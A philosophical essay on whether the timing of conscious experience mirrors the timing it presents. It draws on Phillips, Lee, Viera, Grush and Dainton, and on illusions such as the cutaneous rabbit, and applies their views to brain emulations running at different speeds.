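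The mirroring principle could still be true of this hearing, since it requires the hearing to last as long as the tone seems to last. But the brain's speed, not the tone, would determine how long the hearing lasts, so Phillips's explanation of the match would fail. He could call the case an illusion, as he does with lightning. However, on the same assumption the slow emulation would have this illusion with every sound shorter than about ten seconds. The naive view is about successful perception, and she would hardly ever perceive brief sounds successfully.

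The sense that the piano is slow might not last. Arstila thinks that our sense of normal speed adapts to current conditions, so an emulation who stayed at r = 10 would eventually stop finding the outside world sluggish. Mogensen similarly thinks that time would seem neither fast nor slow to a mind that had always run at high speed. The emulation might learn to call the tone "one second", as her neighbours do, but she would still do ten times as much thinking during it as she did at normal speed.

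### Where the relative account runs out

Phillips credits Lee with the point that someone who speeds up gradually while remaining conscious needs more careful treatment. The difficulty is clear when the change is abrupt. Suppose the emulation hears two notes that each last one real second, a C at r = 10 and then a G at r = 1. If an experience lasts as long as the process that realises it, each hearing lasts one second, so ratio mirroring requires the notes to seem equally long. But relative to her thoughts, the C seems ten times as long as the G.

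Phillips accepts both kinds of comparison, between one event and another and between an event and the thinking that accompanies it, and here they conflict. If the C seems longer, ratio mirroring fails. If the notes seem equal, a listener who insists that the C was much longer is wrong about her own experience, and wrong again each time the speed changes. Phillips could say that she does not perceive how the notes compare in length and only infers it from how much she thought during each. He would then have to explain why she does not perceive which of two neighbouring notes is longer. On the step-indexed view the C seems longer, so anyone who holds it and also thinks that hearing each note takes the same clock time must reject ratio mirroring.

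An emulation could also run unevenly if an operator sped up only the parts of the simulated brain that do the thinking and left hearing at normal speed. It would resemble the climber more closely than an emulation that runs fast throughout. The parts of a brain probably could not work together under such conditions. If they could, Phillips would expect a tone to seem long, because more thinking would accompany it. Supporters of the step-indexed view would have to decide which part's steps count before they could give an answer, since different parts would have completed different amounts of simulated time.

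Phillips also relies on amounts of thinking without saying how to measure them, and Mogensen doubts that there is any natural unit. We can still compare an emulation with her own earlier self, because the same brain goes through the same kinds of process and the speed factor is how many times more of them fit into a second. For two very different minds, Mogensen says, asking which has done more thinking may be like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. Even for one emulation, the speed factor doesn't determine whether a minute of mental arithmetic contains more thinking than a minute of daydreaming, and on Phillips's account the answer should affect how long a tone seems.

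In a sealed emulation, thought and world speed up together, so comparing one with the other gives the same result at any speed. Peacocke described a similar case, Speeded-Up Earth, where everything happens twice as fast as it does here. Phillips holds that a man on Earth and his counterpart on Speeded-Up Earth would have the same experience of duration, while Peacocke uses the example to argue the opposite. David Chalmers, in reply to Peacocke, was sympathetic to the view that temporal experience represents relative, not absolute, times.

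## Evidence that experienced order and the order of experience come apart

Changing a computer's speed challenges the claims about length but not order mirroring, because the computer still works through a melody from beginning to end. The evidence against order mirroring comes from ordinary human perception, where a later event sometimes changes how people experience an earlier one. Psychologists call such effects *postdictive*.

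### Fifteen taps on an arm

In 1972 the psychologists Frank Geldard and Carl Sherrick described an illusion called the cutaneous rabbit. A device taps a person's forearm fifteen times, with each tap lasting two milliseconds. The first five taps land at the wrist, the next five land ten centimetres nearer the elbow, and the last five land ten centimetres beyond that. The person feels taps hopping up her arm at roughly even distances, many of them in places that nothing touched, rather than three clusters. The illusion requires gaps of less than 200 milliseconds between taps and works best with gaps of 40 to 60.

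Someone who receives only the first five taps feels all of them at the wrist, where they landed. So the second tap seems to land further up only because of taps that come after it. Suppose the taps begin 60 milliseconds apart, so that the second begins at 60 milliseconds and the sixth, the first to land away from the wrist, begins at 300. If the felt positions are evenly spread, the person feels the second tap about two centimetres up her arm. But for 240 milliseconds after that tap begins, she is touched only at the wrist, so her brain does not yet have the information it would need to place the tap further up.

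In this illusion, the person is wrong about where some of the taps were but right about their order. It bears on the mirroring principle because order mirroring requires her experience of the second tap to come before her experience of the sixth, yet her brain apparently cannot determine where the second tap was until it has registered the sixth. Dennett distinguished time represented from time of representing, and used effects like this one to argue that the two can differ over short periods.

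Arstila describes the difficulty as a conflict between two theses. The first, *minimal delay*, is that people experience a stimulus as soon as the brain has finished processing it. The second, *temporal isomorphism*, is that events seem to happen in the order in which the brain finishes processing them. Postdictive effects seem to rule out accepting both. Temporal isomorphism differs from the mirroring principle because it compares apparent order with the order of brain processes, not the order of experiences. But anyone who accepts order mirroring, and also thinks that experiences happen at the same time as the brain processes that realise them, is committed to something very close to temporal isomorphism.

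### Overwriting or delay

The philosopher Rick Grush keeps the delay minimal. On his *trajectory estimation model*, each experience is nearly momentary but presents a short stretch of time. Successive experiences present overlapping stretches, so a later experience can present the same moment differently from an earlier one. When the second tap arrives, the person feels it at her wrist. A few taps later, she has a new experience in which the second tap was a little way up her arm, and she has no memory of feeling it anywhere else.

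Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne called explanations of this kind *Orwellian*, after the officials in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* who rewrite the historical record. Phillips classifies Grush's model as Orwellian. Arstila distinguishes the two, because an Orwellian revision alters the memory of an experience, whereas in Grush's model a new experience of the same moment replaces the old one. On either reading, the person has a conscious experience that disappears within a fraction of a second and that she can never report.

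Like the retentional model, Grush's account conflicts with order mirroring for every sequence, even those that people perceive correctly. The cutaneous rabbit illusion is therefore evidence against mirroring only if Grush's account explains it better than rival accounts do.

Barry Dainton gives up minimal delay instead. He thinks conscious experience lags the stimulus by a hundred milliseconds or more, which gives the brain time to use later taps before the person feels the earlier ones. On his account, she feels the second tap once, two centimetres up her arm, and then the rest in order. Dennett and Kinsbourne called this kind of explanation *Stalinesque*, after show trials, in which officials fabricate the evidence before the public sees it. Phillips prefers Dainton's account to Grush's because the naive view allows some delay.

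A brain might have good reason to wait, because signals from the senses are often ambiguous and slightly later signals can clarify them. But the wait would have to be long, at least 240 milliseconds plus processing time in the case above. The brain would have to wait just as long when only five taps were coming, because it could not know that there would be no sixth. Phillips thinks the delay would have to exceed 300 milliseconds to cover the whole range of postdictive effects.

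Dennett objected that people can respond consciously almost as fast as is physically possible. Phillips replies that it is unclear what evidence Dennett has in mind, and that such evidence is controversial. According to Viera, Dainton can also answer that the brain guides action by a different route from the one that produces experience, so a person could flinch from a tap before feeling it. Arstila still finds an added delay implausible, given what scientists know about the speed of neural processing. His "non-linear latency difference view" is meant to explain postdictive effects while keeping both minimal delay and temporal isomorphism.

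### Experiences more basic than their parts

Overwriting and delay are different accounts of what the person feels just after the second tap reaches her brain. A trial with five taps is identical to a trial with fifteen until the sixth tap, so it seems she must feel the same thing just after the second tap in both. If she feels that tap at her wrist, she must later forget this in the fifteen-tap trial, and if she does not, she must feel it late.

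Phillips rejects the assumption that she must feel the same thing. Because he treats half-second stretches of experience as fundamental, what she feels at an instant depends on the stretch around it. Similarly, a dancer photographed in mid-step is waltzing only because of the steps before and after the photograph, and the same posture could have belonged to a tango. On this view, the person has an extended experience of taps at her wrist in the five-tap trial and of taps moving up her arm in the fifteen-tap trial. The sixth tap helps determine which extended experience is taking place, rather than altering one that has already happened. Explaining the trials this way requires neither a delay nor a forgotten experience.

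Phillips has reasons for this view apart from the rabbit. Edmund Husserl objected that the fact that a mental act is spread over time does not explain awareness of time, just as a succession of feelings does not explain a feeling of succession. Phillips thinks this objection would succeed if long experiences consisted of short ones that presented no change. Extensionalists therefore need long experiences to be more basic than short ones.

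Phillips had already reached a similar position through a different argument in *Indiscriminability and experience of change* (2011). Like the batsman, people can see steady motion, yet some movements are too small for them to see. The philosopher Delia Graff Fara thought we must give up one of these claims. Phillips replies that they conflict only if an experience of change is a series of very short, motionless experiences, like the pictures in a zoetrope.

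The opposing view, *punctivism*, holds that a person's experience over an interval depends entirely on her experience at each instant in it. *Motion Perception and the Temporal Metaphysics of Consciousness* defends punctivism against arguments from Phillips and Matthew Soteriou that it cannot explain how we perceive motion.

Builes and Impagnatiello give a more formal reason to deny that basic experiences are extended in time. Suppose that every basic experience lasts at least some minimum time L, and that whether you are conscious now never depends wholly on the future. If you are conscious now, some basic experience that makes you conscious must already be complete, so it must have begun at least L ago. You were therefore conscious then. The same reasoning applies to every earlier time, so you have been conscious forever. Since nobody has, at least one assumption is false, and they reject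 the minimum length. Phillips can keep it by accepting that whether someone is conscious at the start of a conscious life depends on what happens in the next fraction of a second.

The rabbit also raises an original objection about the length of the units. With taps 60 milliseconds apart, the second and sixth taps fall within half a second of each other, so one unit can contain both. But the illusion can occur with gaps of almost 200 milliseconds, and at that spacing the sixth tap begins almost 800 milliseconds after the second. If the second tap still seems to land further up the arm in such a slow series, half a second is too short. Phillips says only that the units are of the order of half a second, so he could make them longer. He would then need a way to measure their length that doesn't depend on how far postdictive effects reach.

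### Changes that nobody sees

Order mirroring concerns events that seem successive. A different illusion raises the question of whether an experience can change without presenting any change. In 2011 the psychologists Jordan Suchow and George Alvarez showed people a ring of dots that constantly changed colour. When the ring stood still, the changes were obvious. When it rotated, the dots seemed to stop changing, although they were changing as fast as before. The same happened with changes in brightness, size and shape. Suchow and Alvarez called the effect *silencing*, and found that people could still correctly judge the dots' current state.

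Watzl (2012), in *Silencing the experience of change*, uses the illusion to argue against views on which the temporal content of a visual experience closely matches its temporal layout. If a dot in the rotating ring turns from red to green, and the viewer sees it first as red and later as green, her experience has changed even though the dot seems not to have changed. Her experience then has successive stages that match no successive stages in what it presents.

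In *Breaking the silence*, Phillips replies that the mirroring principle, which Watzl attacks, requires an experience that presents change to change itself. The principle allows an experience to change without presenting change, so a viewer who has such an experience is no counterexample. For a counterexample, Watzl needs the viewer's experience to present the dot as *staying the same* while that experience changes.

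It is hard to tell which of these happens, because people would probably say in either case that the dots had stopped changing. If the dots do look steady, a defender of mirroring could suggest that each dot's apparent colour stays constant for a fraction of a second, then jumps between one unified stretch of experience and the next. Experimenters could look for such jumps by asking people to match a dot's colour at many closely spaced moments.

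Silencing is a bigger problem for Lee's "cinematic view" than for Phillips, because on that view the temporal layout of an experience explains what it presents. If a change in experience were enough to present a change, a viewer who saw the dot as red and then as green would see it change. A cinematic theorist would have to add that only some changes in experience present a change.

### How the brain makes a sequence available

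Lee's argument for the atomic view does not depend on illusions. It starts from the way the brain combines successive inputs into one signal, and its steps, as Viera reports them, are roughly these:

1. Before people can report the timing of events, reason about it or use it to plan complex movements, the brain must combine traces of the earlier and later events. Lee calls this *trace integration*.
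2. Without strong evidence to the contrary, we should assume that people can use the contents of their experience in these ways.
3. We should therefore assume that the output of trace integration is what realises experiences of time.
4. That output represents all the events together, either at one time or over one interval.
5. Experiences have the same timing if the processes that realise them have the same timing.
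6. So the experience of the earlier event and the experience of the later event have the same timing, and the whole experience is an atom.

When thunder follows a flash of lightning, we cannot experience the flash as coming before the thunder until the thunder arrives. By then the brain's response to the flash is over, and the flash can affect processing only through a trace it left behind. The brain therefore has to recode the sequence, for instance as a pattern of firing rates across a group of neurons. If that pattern realises the experience, the experiences of the flash and the thunder occur together, and order mirroring is false of every succession that a single atom presents.

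Viera accepts that the brain needs trace integration but thinks Lee's conclusion does not follow. He considers a tone that lasts 80 milliseconds. The brain state that makes this duration available for report comes at the end of a process, and earlier the brain may have represented the tone as having lasted 50 milliseconds, then 60, then 70. If the experience is the whole process and not just its last state, it has parts in the right order, and the extensionalist can agree with Lee about everything the brain does.

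The dispute then depends on whether the build-up realises the experience along with the output. Lee chooses the output alone because people can use what they experience, and only the output is available for use. But a process can be part of an experience even if other brain systems receive only its final result. Viera adds that atomists cannot insist on looking only at the brain's present state, because they agree that experiences take time. Trace integration is therefore compatible with mirroring, but an extensionalist still needs evidence that the build-up has parts of the right kind and that those parts belong to the experience.

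### Different systems for different temporal properties

Viera's claim that only some timing mechanisms preserve mirroring requires that we have more than one. In one drug study, haloperidol and midazolam both made people worse at judging durations of about a second, but only haloperidol made them worse at judging durations of about 50 milliseconds. Magnetic stimulation of part of the frontal cortex disrupts timing over seconds, while stimulation of the cerebellum disrupts timing over milliseconds. Rapid eye movements make visual events seem shorter without affecting the apparent length of sounds. Viera also found no record of anyone who had lost the ability to perceive time altogether, though one might expect such cases if a single mechanism handled all timing.

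Separate mechanisms could still all work in the same way, so Viera compares two in detail. One times short durations within a single sense, such as that of the 80-millisecond tone. *State-dependent network* models explain this timing without a dedicated clock. A sound sets off changing activity in a network of neurons, and the state of that activity indicates how long ago the sound began, much as ripples on a pond indicate how long ago a pebble fell.

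If a second pebble falls before the water is still, the new ripples depend partly on the old ones. The models therefore predict that an earlier sound will affect how well people judge a short tone's duration. In 2007, Karmarkar and Buonomano found that people judged the duration less accurately when the interval between the tone and an earlier one varied from trial to trial than when the interval was fixed. The effect disappeared for tones longer than about 300 milliseconds, which suggests that a different mechanism times those. In the pond, the state that indicates 70 milliseconds comes before the state that indicates 80. Viera concludes that experiences of such short durations satisfy mirroring.

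His other case concerns the order of events across different senses or between an action and its result. When people repeatedly press a button that causes a flash after a short delay, they come to experience the press and the flash as closer together. If the experimenter then shortens or removes the delay, some people experience the flash as coming before they pressed the button. The signals from the finger and the eye may be the same as before the adaptation, yet the apparent order is different.

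In a model that Viera takes from Cai, Stetson and Eagleman, some neurons respond most strongly when one signal leads another by a particular interval. They feed two opposing groups of cells, one for "press first" and one for "flash first", and the balance between the groups determines the apparent order. Repeated exposure to the delay between press and flash shifts the balance. Viera concludes that order mirroring fails here, because the activity of these cells does not divide into an experience of the press followed by an experience of the flash.

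An extensionalist could reply that the opposing cells act before any experience occurs, and that a later stage produces the two experiences in the apparent order. Viera answers that the model explains the perceived order without this extra stage, which is a good reason to leave the stage out if nothing else supports it. But an extensionalist who thinks that introspection supports mirroring has a reason to add it, so Viera's case is less decisive than a measurement of when the two experiences occurred would be.

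If Viera is right, there is no general answer to whether experience mirrors its content. In his two cases, the evidence from the brain for mirroring is weaker for order across the senses than for short relative durations within one sense. This is awkward for the mirroring principle, because introspection seemed to support it at least as well for order as for duration.

### What an emulation would inherit

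A sufficiently detailed emulation would copy the ripples, the opposing cells and whatever produces the cutaneous rabbit. The consequences below are this report's own derivations. Because a sealed run at a constant speed preserves order and ratios, Viera's verdicts would also apply to the emulation. At r = 10, the network would reach its 70-millisecond state after 7 milliseconds of clock time and its 80-millisecond state after 8. Experiences of the order of a press and a flash would lack matching parts at every speed, as they do in people.

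An emulation that felt taps from the outside world might not experience the rabbit illusion. If real taps began 60 milliseconds apart and the emulation ran at r = 10, they would reach its simulated skin 600 milliseconds apart in simulated time. That is far beyond the 200-millisecond limit, so the emulation should feel three clusters in the right places. To produce the illusion, an experimenter would have to deliver the taps about six milliseconds apart.

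Another difference is that neurons work simultaneously, while a computer may update its simulated neurons one by one within each step. *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time* (2026) treats the timing of conscious processes as a question about synchrony and concurrency, and gives formal rules for when conditions that each hold at some time within a window also hold together. For example, two lamps can each light up during the same minute without ever being lit at the same moment. If experience requires many neurons to be active together in real time, an emulation could go through the right states in the right order and still lack what makes those states an experience in a brain, and Viera's verdicts would then not be evidence about the emulation.

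### A half-second that takes 5.8 days

Phillips's reply to the rabbit depends on extended experiences that a person completes in about half a second. This report's own test applies that reply to an emulation running at r = 0.000001, or one millionth of normal speed. If each step represents 0.1 milliseconds, the computer takes 100 seconds to complete one. An experience that takes a person half a second spans 5,000 steps, so the computer takes 500,000 seconds, or about 5.8 days, to complete it.

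Suppose that a simulated device gives the emulation its second tap at noon on Monday. With taps 60 milliseconds apart in simulated time, the fifth arrives on Wednesday afternoon and the sixth would arrive early on Thursday morning. On Wednesday evening the operator tosses a coin. On heads he lets the device deliver the other ten taps, and on tails he switches it off. Ignoring the time that signals take to travel through the simulated brain, the three accounts differ about the second tap:

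| Account | What she feels on Tuesday | If the coin lands heads | If the coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grush | The tap at her wrist | A later experience presents the tap two centimetres up her arm | No later experience moves it |
| Dainton | Nothing of this tap yet | She first feels it on Thursday or later, two centimetres up | She first feels it on Thursday or later, at her wrist |
| Phillips | It depends on the coin | On Tuesday she was feeling a tap two centimetres up | On Tuesday she was feeling a tap at her wrist |

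Phillips has to say that where the subject feels the tap on Tuesday depends on a coin that nobody tosses until Wednesday. This means there is an even chance on Tuesday that she is feeling the tap at her wrist. Builes and Impagnatiello find a similar result absurd. In a variant of their bomb example, the bomb has an even chance of going off, and they think it absurd that there could therefore be an even chance that someone is conscious at noon.

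Phillips can answer, without contradiction, that human experience already depends on the future in this way for about a quarter of a second, and that lengthening the period adds nothing new in principle. But the slow run makes the dependence harder to accept, because a quarter of a second leaves no time for anyone to intervene, while here the operator can take a night to decide. The dependence is less strange if nobody intervenes. In a sealed run without random events, the simulation's state on Monday already determines every later step, so a faster computer could work out by Monday evening where she would feel the tap.

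Suppose instead that the operator stops the computer on Wednesday evening, after the fifth tap, and never restarts it. Phillips could say that she never experienced the taps, because the half-second was never completed. More than two days of computing would then have contained no experience of the taps, although the same computing would have contained one if the operator had let it continue. Or he could say that stopping the computer ended the unit early, so she had a shorter experience of five taps at her wrist.

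If the operator restarts the computer a year later, the simulation goes through exactly the same steps as it would have without the stop. After the remaining taps, she says that all fifteen hopped evenly up her arm. If the stop ended the unit, she is wrong about the early taps, which she felt at her wrist and no longer remembers feeling there. This is the kind of forgotten experience that Phillips wanted to avoid. If the unit continued across the year, what she felt before the stop depends on the restart, as with the two paused computers.

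Overlapping units, which Foster and Dainton accept, would help with part of the problem. If one unit ends just as the computer stops, she is conscious at that moment because of an experience that is already complete. But that unit presents the second tap at her wrist. If the run continues, a later unit that includes the sixth tap presents the second tap two centimetres up her arm. She would then have felt the same tap in two places, as on Grush's account, but units that overlap by sharing parts cannot differ in a part they share. To prevent this, Phillips would have to say that the earlier unit exists only if the computer stops.

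He could instead hold that a unit lasts half a second of clock time at any speed. In that time the computer completes only 1/200 of a step, so no unit would contain two different taps, and she would feel no movement up her arm even though she reported it. He could also deny that anything running so slowly is conscious. Either way, he gives up sameness, the claim that the same computation produces the same experience at any speed.

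Dainton's delay gives a better account of the coin toss. On his view, she has not yet felt the second tap when the operator tosses the coin, so the toss affects only a future experience. If the computer stops before Thursday, she never feels that tap. But Dainton also thinks that an experience takes about half a second to unfold, so he too must say what she has experienced if the computer stops partway through one.

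## Whether denying the principle yields step-indexed time

Denying the mirroring principle removes an obstacle to step-indexed time. If hearing a note need not take as long as the note seems to last, a fast emulation can hear a two-second note in two milliseconds. But step-indexed time also covers longer stretches, such as headaches and afternoons. It implies that fifteen simulated minutes of headache should seem three times as long as five, however long the computer takes to run them. No single experience presents more than a few seconds, so the length of a headache has to come from something other than the content of one experience.

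### Atoms and snapshots

Lee denies the principle in *Temporal Experience and the Temporal Structure of Experience* because he holds the atomic view, on which hearing a knock followed by a ring is not made up of two shorter hearings.

Each of Lee's atoms of experience takes time but contains no shorter experiences, perhaps because the stages of the underlying brain process are too brief to produce an experience by themselves. Atoms can also overlap in time without sharing any parts, so the stream of consciousness may be "a kind of messy continuum". The atomic view therefore differs from the discrete view, on which experience comes in separate frames.

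Neighbouring atoms can also conflict. One may present a flash before a bang and the next may present the bang first, because the brain has revised its estimate. Each atom then has its own small timeline, and these may not all fit into a single timeline.

The snapshot, or cinematic, model comes in several versions. In *The significance of temporal experience*, his introduction to a handbook on the subject, Phillips describes Philippe Chuard's version. Its snapshots are very short, perhaps instantaneous, and none presents a relation between things that happen at different times.

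Simon Prosser's snapshots are "dynamic". Each concerns a single moment but can represent motion at that moment, much as a speedometer gives a car's speed at an instant. Phillips notes that vision science offers some support for this. In a successful model by Alan Johnston and colleagues, the brain calculates motion over a region and a period, then assigns the result to one point and one instant.

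Builes and Impagnatiello deny that basic experiences have a minimum length. They defend a snapshot view they call Time-Slice Internalism, on which a person's basic experiences at an instant depend only on her intrinsic physical state at that instant and any laws connecting physical states to experiences. They compare experience to a film, which has a definite image whenever it is paused.

| Model | What one basic experience presents | Whether the mirroring principle holds |
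|---|---|---|
| Atomic (Lee) | A succession or a duration | No, because the atom has no matching parts |
| Static snapshot (Chuard) | Things at one moment | Yes, because there is no duration or order to match |
| Dynamic snapshot (Prosser) | One moment, including motion | No, because a momentary experience presents motion without changing |

All three models allow the content of an experience to be independent of clock speed. The numbers in memory that determine an atom's content, or determine the speed of a falling cup in a dynamic snapshot, are the same however fast the computer reaches them, just as the count of 2,000 is for the emulated note. A static snapshot presents no duration that a change of clock speed could alter.

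However, none of the models guarantees this independence without sameness, the claim that the same computation produces the same experience at any speed. Time-Slice Internalism does not imply sameness, since it ensures the same experience only for people in the same physical state. A fast chip and a slow one can hold the same numbers and still differ physically, for example in the currents flowing through them. Builes and Impagnatiello could consistently say that this difference affects experience.

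### Five minutes and fifteen

Three original cases test whether atoms or snapshots can add up to a headache of a certain length. In each, an emulation has a headache of constant intensity, and each step represents 0.1 milliseconds.

| Run | Speed factor | Simulated time | Steps | Clock time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 minutes | 3 million | 5 minutes |
| B | 1 | 15 minutes | 9 million | 15 minutes |
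| C | 3 | 15 minutes | 9 million | 5 minutes |

On the step-indexed view, the headaches in B and C both seem three times as long as the one in A.

An atomist might try to reach this result by adding up the durations that the atoms present. Suppose a new atom begins every tenth of a second of simulated time and each presents the last half-second. Run A then contains 3,000 atoms, and their presented durations add up to 25 minutes, because neighbouring atoms present much of the same pain. To get five minutes, the atomist has to count only the tenth of a second that each atom adds.

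With a melody, the contents show how much time the next atom adds. If one atom presents a C and an E, and the next presents the same E and a G, the E shows how the two line up. But every atom in the headache has the same content, pain throughout the last half-second, and that content doesn't show whether the next atom adds a tenth of a second or four-tenths. The number of steps between the two atoms would settle this, but it makes no difference to what either atom is like.

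Lee reaches a stronger conclusion through the case of Quickly and Slowly, the two people for whom the same tone seems to have different lengths. For an atomist, this difference lies in the atoms that the tone causes in each of them. If both are in equally intense pain for five minutes, Quickly's pain feels just like Slowly's at every moment. Slowly may have more thoughts in that time, and if she stops to reflect, the pain may seem to have lasted longer. But these are relations between the pain and her other mental states, and the two pains do not differ in themselves.

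An emulation at r = 2 that perceives the outside world would be roughly in Slowly's position, and one at r = 1 would be in Quickly's. (Slowly's mind works faster, so events seem slow to her.) After five minutes of pain by the wall clock, the faster emulation has completed twice as much simulated time. A step-indexed theorist would say that the faster emulation's pain seemed twice as long, whereas on Lee's view the two pains seemed equally long.

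The argument also applies to one person at one speed. Lee pairs each moment t of a five-minute pain with moment 3t of a fifteen-minute pain, as one could do with runs A and B. The pain feels the same at both moments of every pair. If clock time makes no felt difference, and a long experience feels the way it does only because of how its moments feel, then the two pains feel exactly alike and neither has a felt length of its own. Allowing atoms to last for some time does not avoid this conclusion, because one could instead pair millisecond-long atoms centred on those moments.

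Lee trusts the theory over the intuition that the longer pain is worse. Mogensen considers the same kind of pairing but finds that intuition obviously right, so he concludes that two experiences are not equivalent just because their moments match.

The step-indexed theorist has a problem here because she shares Lee's assumption that clock time makes no felt difference. Someone who thinks clock time matters can say that the headache in B is longer than the one in A because it took more clock time. The step-indexed theorist cannot say this, since it would also make the headache in B longer than the one in C. She has to attribute the difference to the extra six million steps, although they do not change how any moment feels. So she needs long stretches of experience to have a felt length beyond the character of their moments, and on the atomic view they have no such length.

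### A length that belongs to the stream

Lee calls the missing property a *phenomenal metric*, and cites Dainton as accepting it or something close to it. Such a metric would belong to extended stretches of experience and be part of what it is like to have them. It would measure these stretches, at least roughly, and reflect how long they feel. If there is such a metric, the headache in B can have three times the phenomenal duration of the headache in A even though their moments are alike.

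No one would feel how fast their experience flows, even so. In an example of Lee's, one viewer watches a film in two hours and another watches an accelerated version in one. If the second viewer's mind works twice as fast, the two viewers' experiences can match scene by scene. The rate at which experience flows is the amount of phenomenal time per unit of clock time, and clock time is not part of what an experience is like. So an emulation in a sealed run at r = 1,000 would not feel that she was living through a thousand phenomenal seconds every clock second.

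One of Lee's three arguments against a phenomenal metric is that if one metric covered the whole stream, anything that stretched one experience would stretch every experience that accompanied it. The flicker findings seem to show that this does not happen, but that evidence is thin. Another argument is that the metric conflicts with the atomic view, but this will not persuade people like Viera, who think brains can integrate traces of past events without having atomic experiences.

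His other argument does not depend on either of these points. An atomist could try to construct a metric from the density of experience, such as the amount of information that reaches consciousness per second. Lee replies that a brain might use the flow of information to track time even if felt duration does not consist in that flow. Similarly, an hourglass uses sand to measure an hour, but an hour is not an amount of sand. A creature could have rich experiences but no mechanism for tracking time, and then the density of its experiences would give it no sense of how long anything lasted. Another creature might track time with a dedicated circuit that did not depend on the flow of information.

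Lee also points out that hearing picks out finer temporal detail than vision, yet time doesn't seem to pass more slowly in hearing. Closing your eyes cuts off much information without making time seem to speed up. He raises a similar objection to Phillips's account of duration in terms of mental activity. He thinks the account could work only if the brain has a mechanism that uses that activity to measure time.

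Lee's objection also applies to computational steps, though he does not discuss them. If every timing mechanism in an emulated brain had failed, the computer could still complete nine million steps of headache, and the emulation would have no sense of how long the headache had lasted. A believer in step-indexed time can reply that a pain can be long for someone who is not keeping track of time. That is the ordinary view of pain, and Lee's argument does not refute it, because he assumes that felt duration has to involve some perception of duration. But the believer then has to explain what makes the pain feel long, if neither the character of any moment nor a sense of time passing does.

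### How long it seemed afterwards

Without a phenomenal metric, the closest thing Lee can find to a felt length is how long an episode of pain seems, in retrospect, to have lasted. He thinks this *retrospective duration* is extrinsic to the episode because it consists in a relation between the pain and a later impression, much as a town's fame consists in what people elsewhere think of it.

In a sealed emulation, the later impression comes from simulated memory, which is the same at any clock speed. The headaches in B and C would therefore leave the same impression, normally of a longer headache than the one in A. But memory need not match simulated time. Mogensen compares six minutes of pain with one minute of pain plus false memories of five earlier minutes of pain. During the last minute the two are indistinguishable. For an emulation, the six-minute version takes 3.6 million steps and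 the one-minute version takes 600,000. Both would have the same retrospective duration, but on the step-indexed view the first pain would be six times as long as the second.

Psychologists also distinguish how quickly someone felt time was passing from her estimate of how long something lasted, and when she looks back, "how long it seemed" could refer to either. Mogensen cites studies by Sylvie Droit-Volet and colleagues in which people's reports of the two were unrelated for sounds of up to half a minute, and related only over longer periods.

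Lee admits that his view has problems. If someone offered to intervene straight after a painful procedure and make it seem to have been short, this would hardly make the procedure more attractive. He compares the offer to anaesthetics that reportedly do not reduce the pain but prevent patients from remembering it. Another problem is that a pain could have many retrospective durations, because the impression of its length can change depending on when the person reflects. A disorienting pain may leave no impression of its length, and so would have no retrospective duration.

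Lee accepts both of these unwelcome consequences. He thinks that introspection does not contradict his view, because the belief that five minutes and an hour of pain differ in themselves is a natural theoretical assumption. This defence is weak, because Lee cannot show by introspection that the difference is absent either, and he grants that denying it conflicts with deeply held ideas about pain.

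A further difficulty leads back towards step-indexed time. If Quickly and Slowly both remember their pains accurately, and the pains seem to have had different lengths, their impressions have to be impressions of something. Lee suggests, as he does for tones, that it is a relation between the event's clock duration and the speed of processes in the person's brain. He does not apply this to emulations, but the consequence is easy to derive. Suppose some internal process ticks once every u seconds of simulated time. At speed factor r, each tick takes u / r seconds of clock time. A pain that lasts for clock time T therefore lasts for this many ticks:

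T ÷ (u / r) = rT / u = S / u

Here S is the simulated time, and the clock speed cancels out. With a tick every tenth of a simulated second, the headache in A lasts 3,000 ticks and the headaches in B and C last 9,000 each. A step-indexed theorist wants these proportions, and they hold whether or not anyone reflects on the headache.

However, the theorist still has to say which process sets the tick, since the brain seems to have several timing mechanisms, and why this relation should count as how long the pain *felt*. According to Phillips's summary of a later chapter, Lee himself finds serious difficulties in the idea that people experience duration relative to the rate of some internal process. The chapter does not solve the problem of how the same event could seem longer to one person than to another when neither is under an illusion.

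### Counting frames

One candidate for the tick is a frame of experience. In 1864 von Baer proposed that conscious experience is a succession of separate frames, and that the speed at which they succeed one another is our basic standard for measuring time. Merino-Rajme (2014) gives a modern version in *A Quantum Theory of Felt Duration*. She divides experience into *quanta*, each of which presents a unified arrangement of qualities and corresponds to a specious present. We experience what a single quantum presents as lasting one subjective unit of time. The felt length of a long event is the number of quanta that pass during it, and that of a short event is the share of one quantum it seems to fill, so both are on a single scale.

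Frames would block Lee's pairing of five minutes with fifteen. Lee can pair the moments of a five-minute interval one-to-one with those of a fifteen-minute interval because each contains infinitely many. But if frames last 450 milliseconds, the headache in A contains about 667 of them and the headache in B contains 2,000, so Lee cannot pair them one-to-one.

Mogensen reviews the evidence that human experience comes in frames. In films, wheels sometimes seem to spin backwards because the camera captures each frame just before the wheel completes a turn. People can see the same illusion when they look directly at a spinning disc in constant light, which suggests that vision also samples the world at intervals.

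Michael Herzog and colleagues tested how long the intervals are. They showed people a stream of vertical lines, some of which had a small sideways offset. Two offsets in opposite directions cancelled out if they occurred within 450 milliseconds. The researchers then presented three offsets, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds. The third came only 160 milliseconds after the second, so a window that slid along continuously should have combined them. Instead, the first and second cancelled and the third remained separate. We would expect this if the brain processes vision in blocks of about 450 milliseconds, because the first block would close before the third offset arrived.

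Other researchers connect frames with the brain's alpha rhythm, which cycles 8 to 12 times a second. When the rhythm is slower, people are worse at telling apart events that are close in time. Mioni and colleagues sped up or slowed down the rhythm with a weak alternating current applied to the scalp, which lengthened or shortened people's judgments of how long a stimulus lasted. Judged duration may differ from felt duration, however. The psychologist Peter White reviewed the evidence for discrete frames and found it unpersuasive. The studies may also be measuring different things, since a frame of 450 milliseconds is about four times as long as an alpha cycle.

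Even if there are frames, Mogensen doubts that their number measures how much pain a person has had. Nothing about consciousness seems to require frames, so a continuous mind should be possible. If we count the experiences in one minute of such a mind's pain, we could say that there is no number, that there are uncountably many, or that there is exactly one, since nothing interrupts the pain. If there is exactly one, then eight hours of pain between two periods of unconsciousness would be no worse than one second. Mogensen's argument is about how bad the pain is, but counting this way would also make the eight-hour pain no longer than the one-second pain.

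A defender of frames could reply that felt duration depends on frames only in minds that have them. This reply would cover an emulation of a human brain, if human brains have frames. The frames would belong to the simulated brain, not the computer, so an engineer who halved the interval per step would double the number of steps without adding any frames. At r = 3 the frames would pass three times as fast, and the headache in C would contain as many as the one in B.

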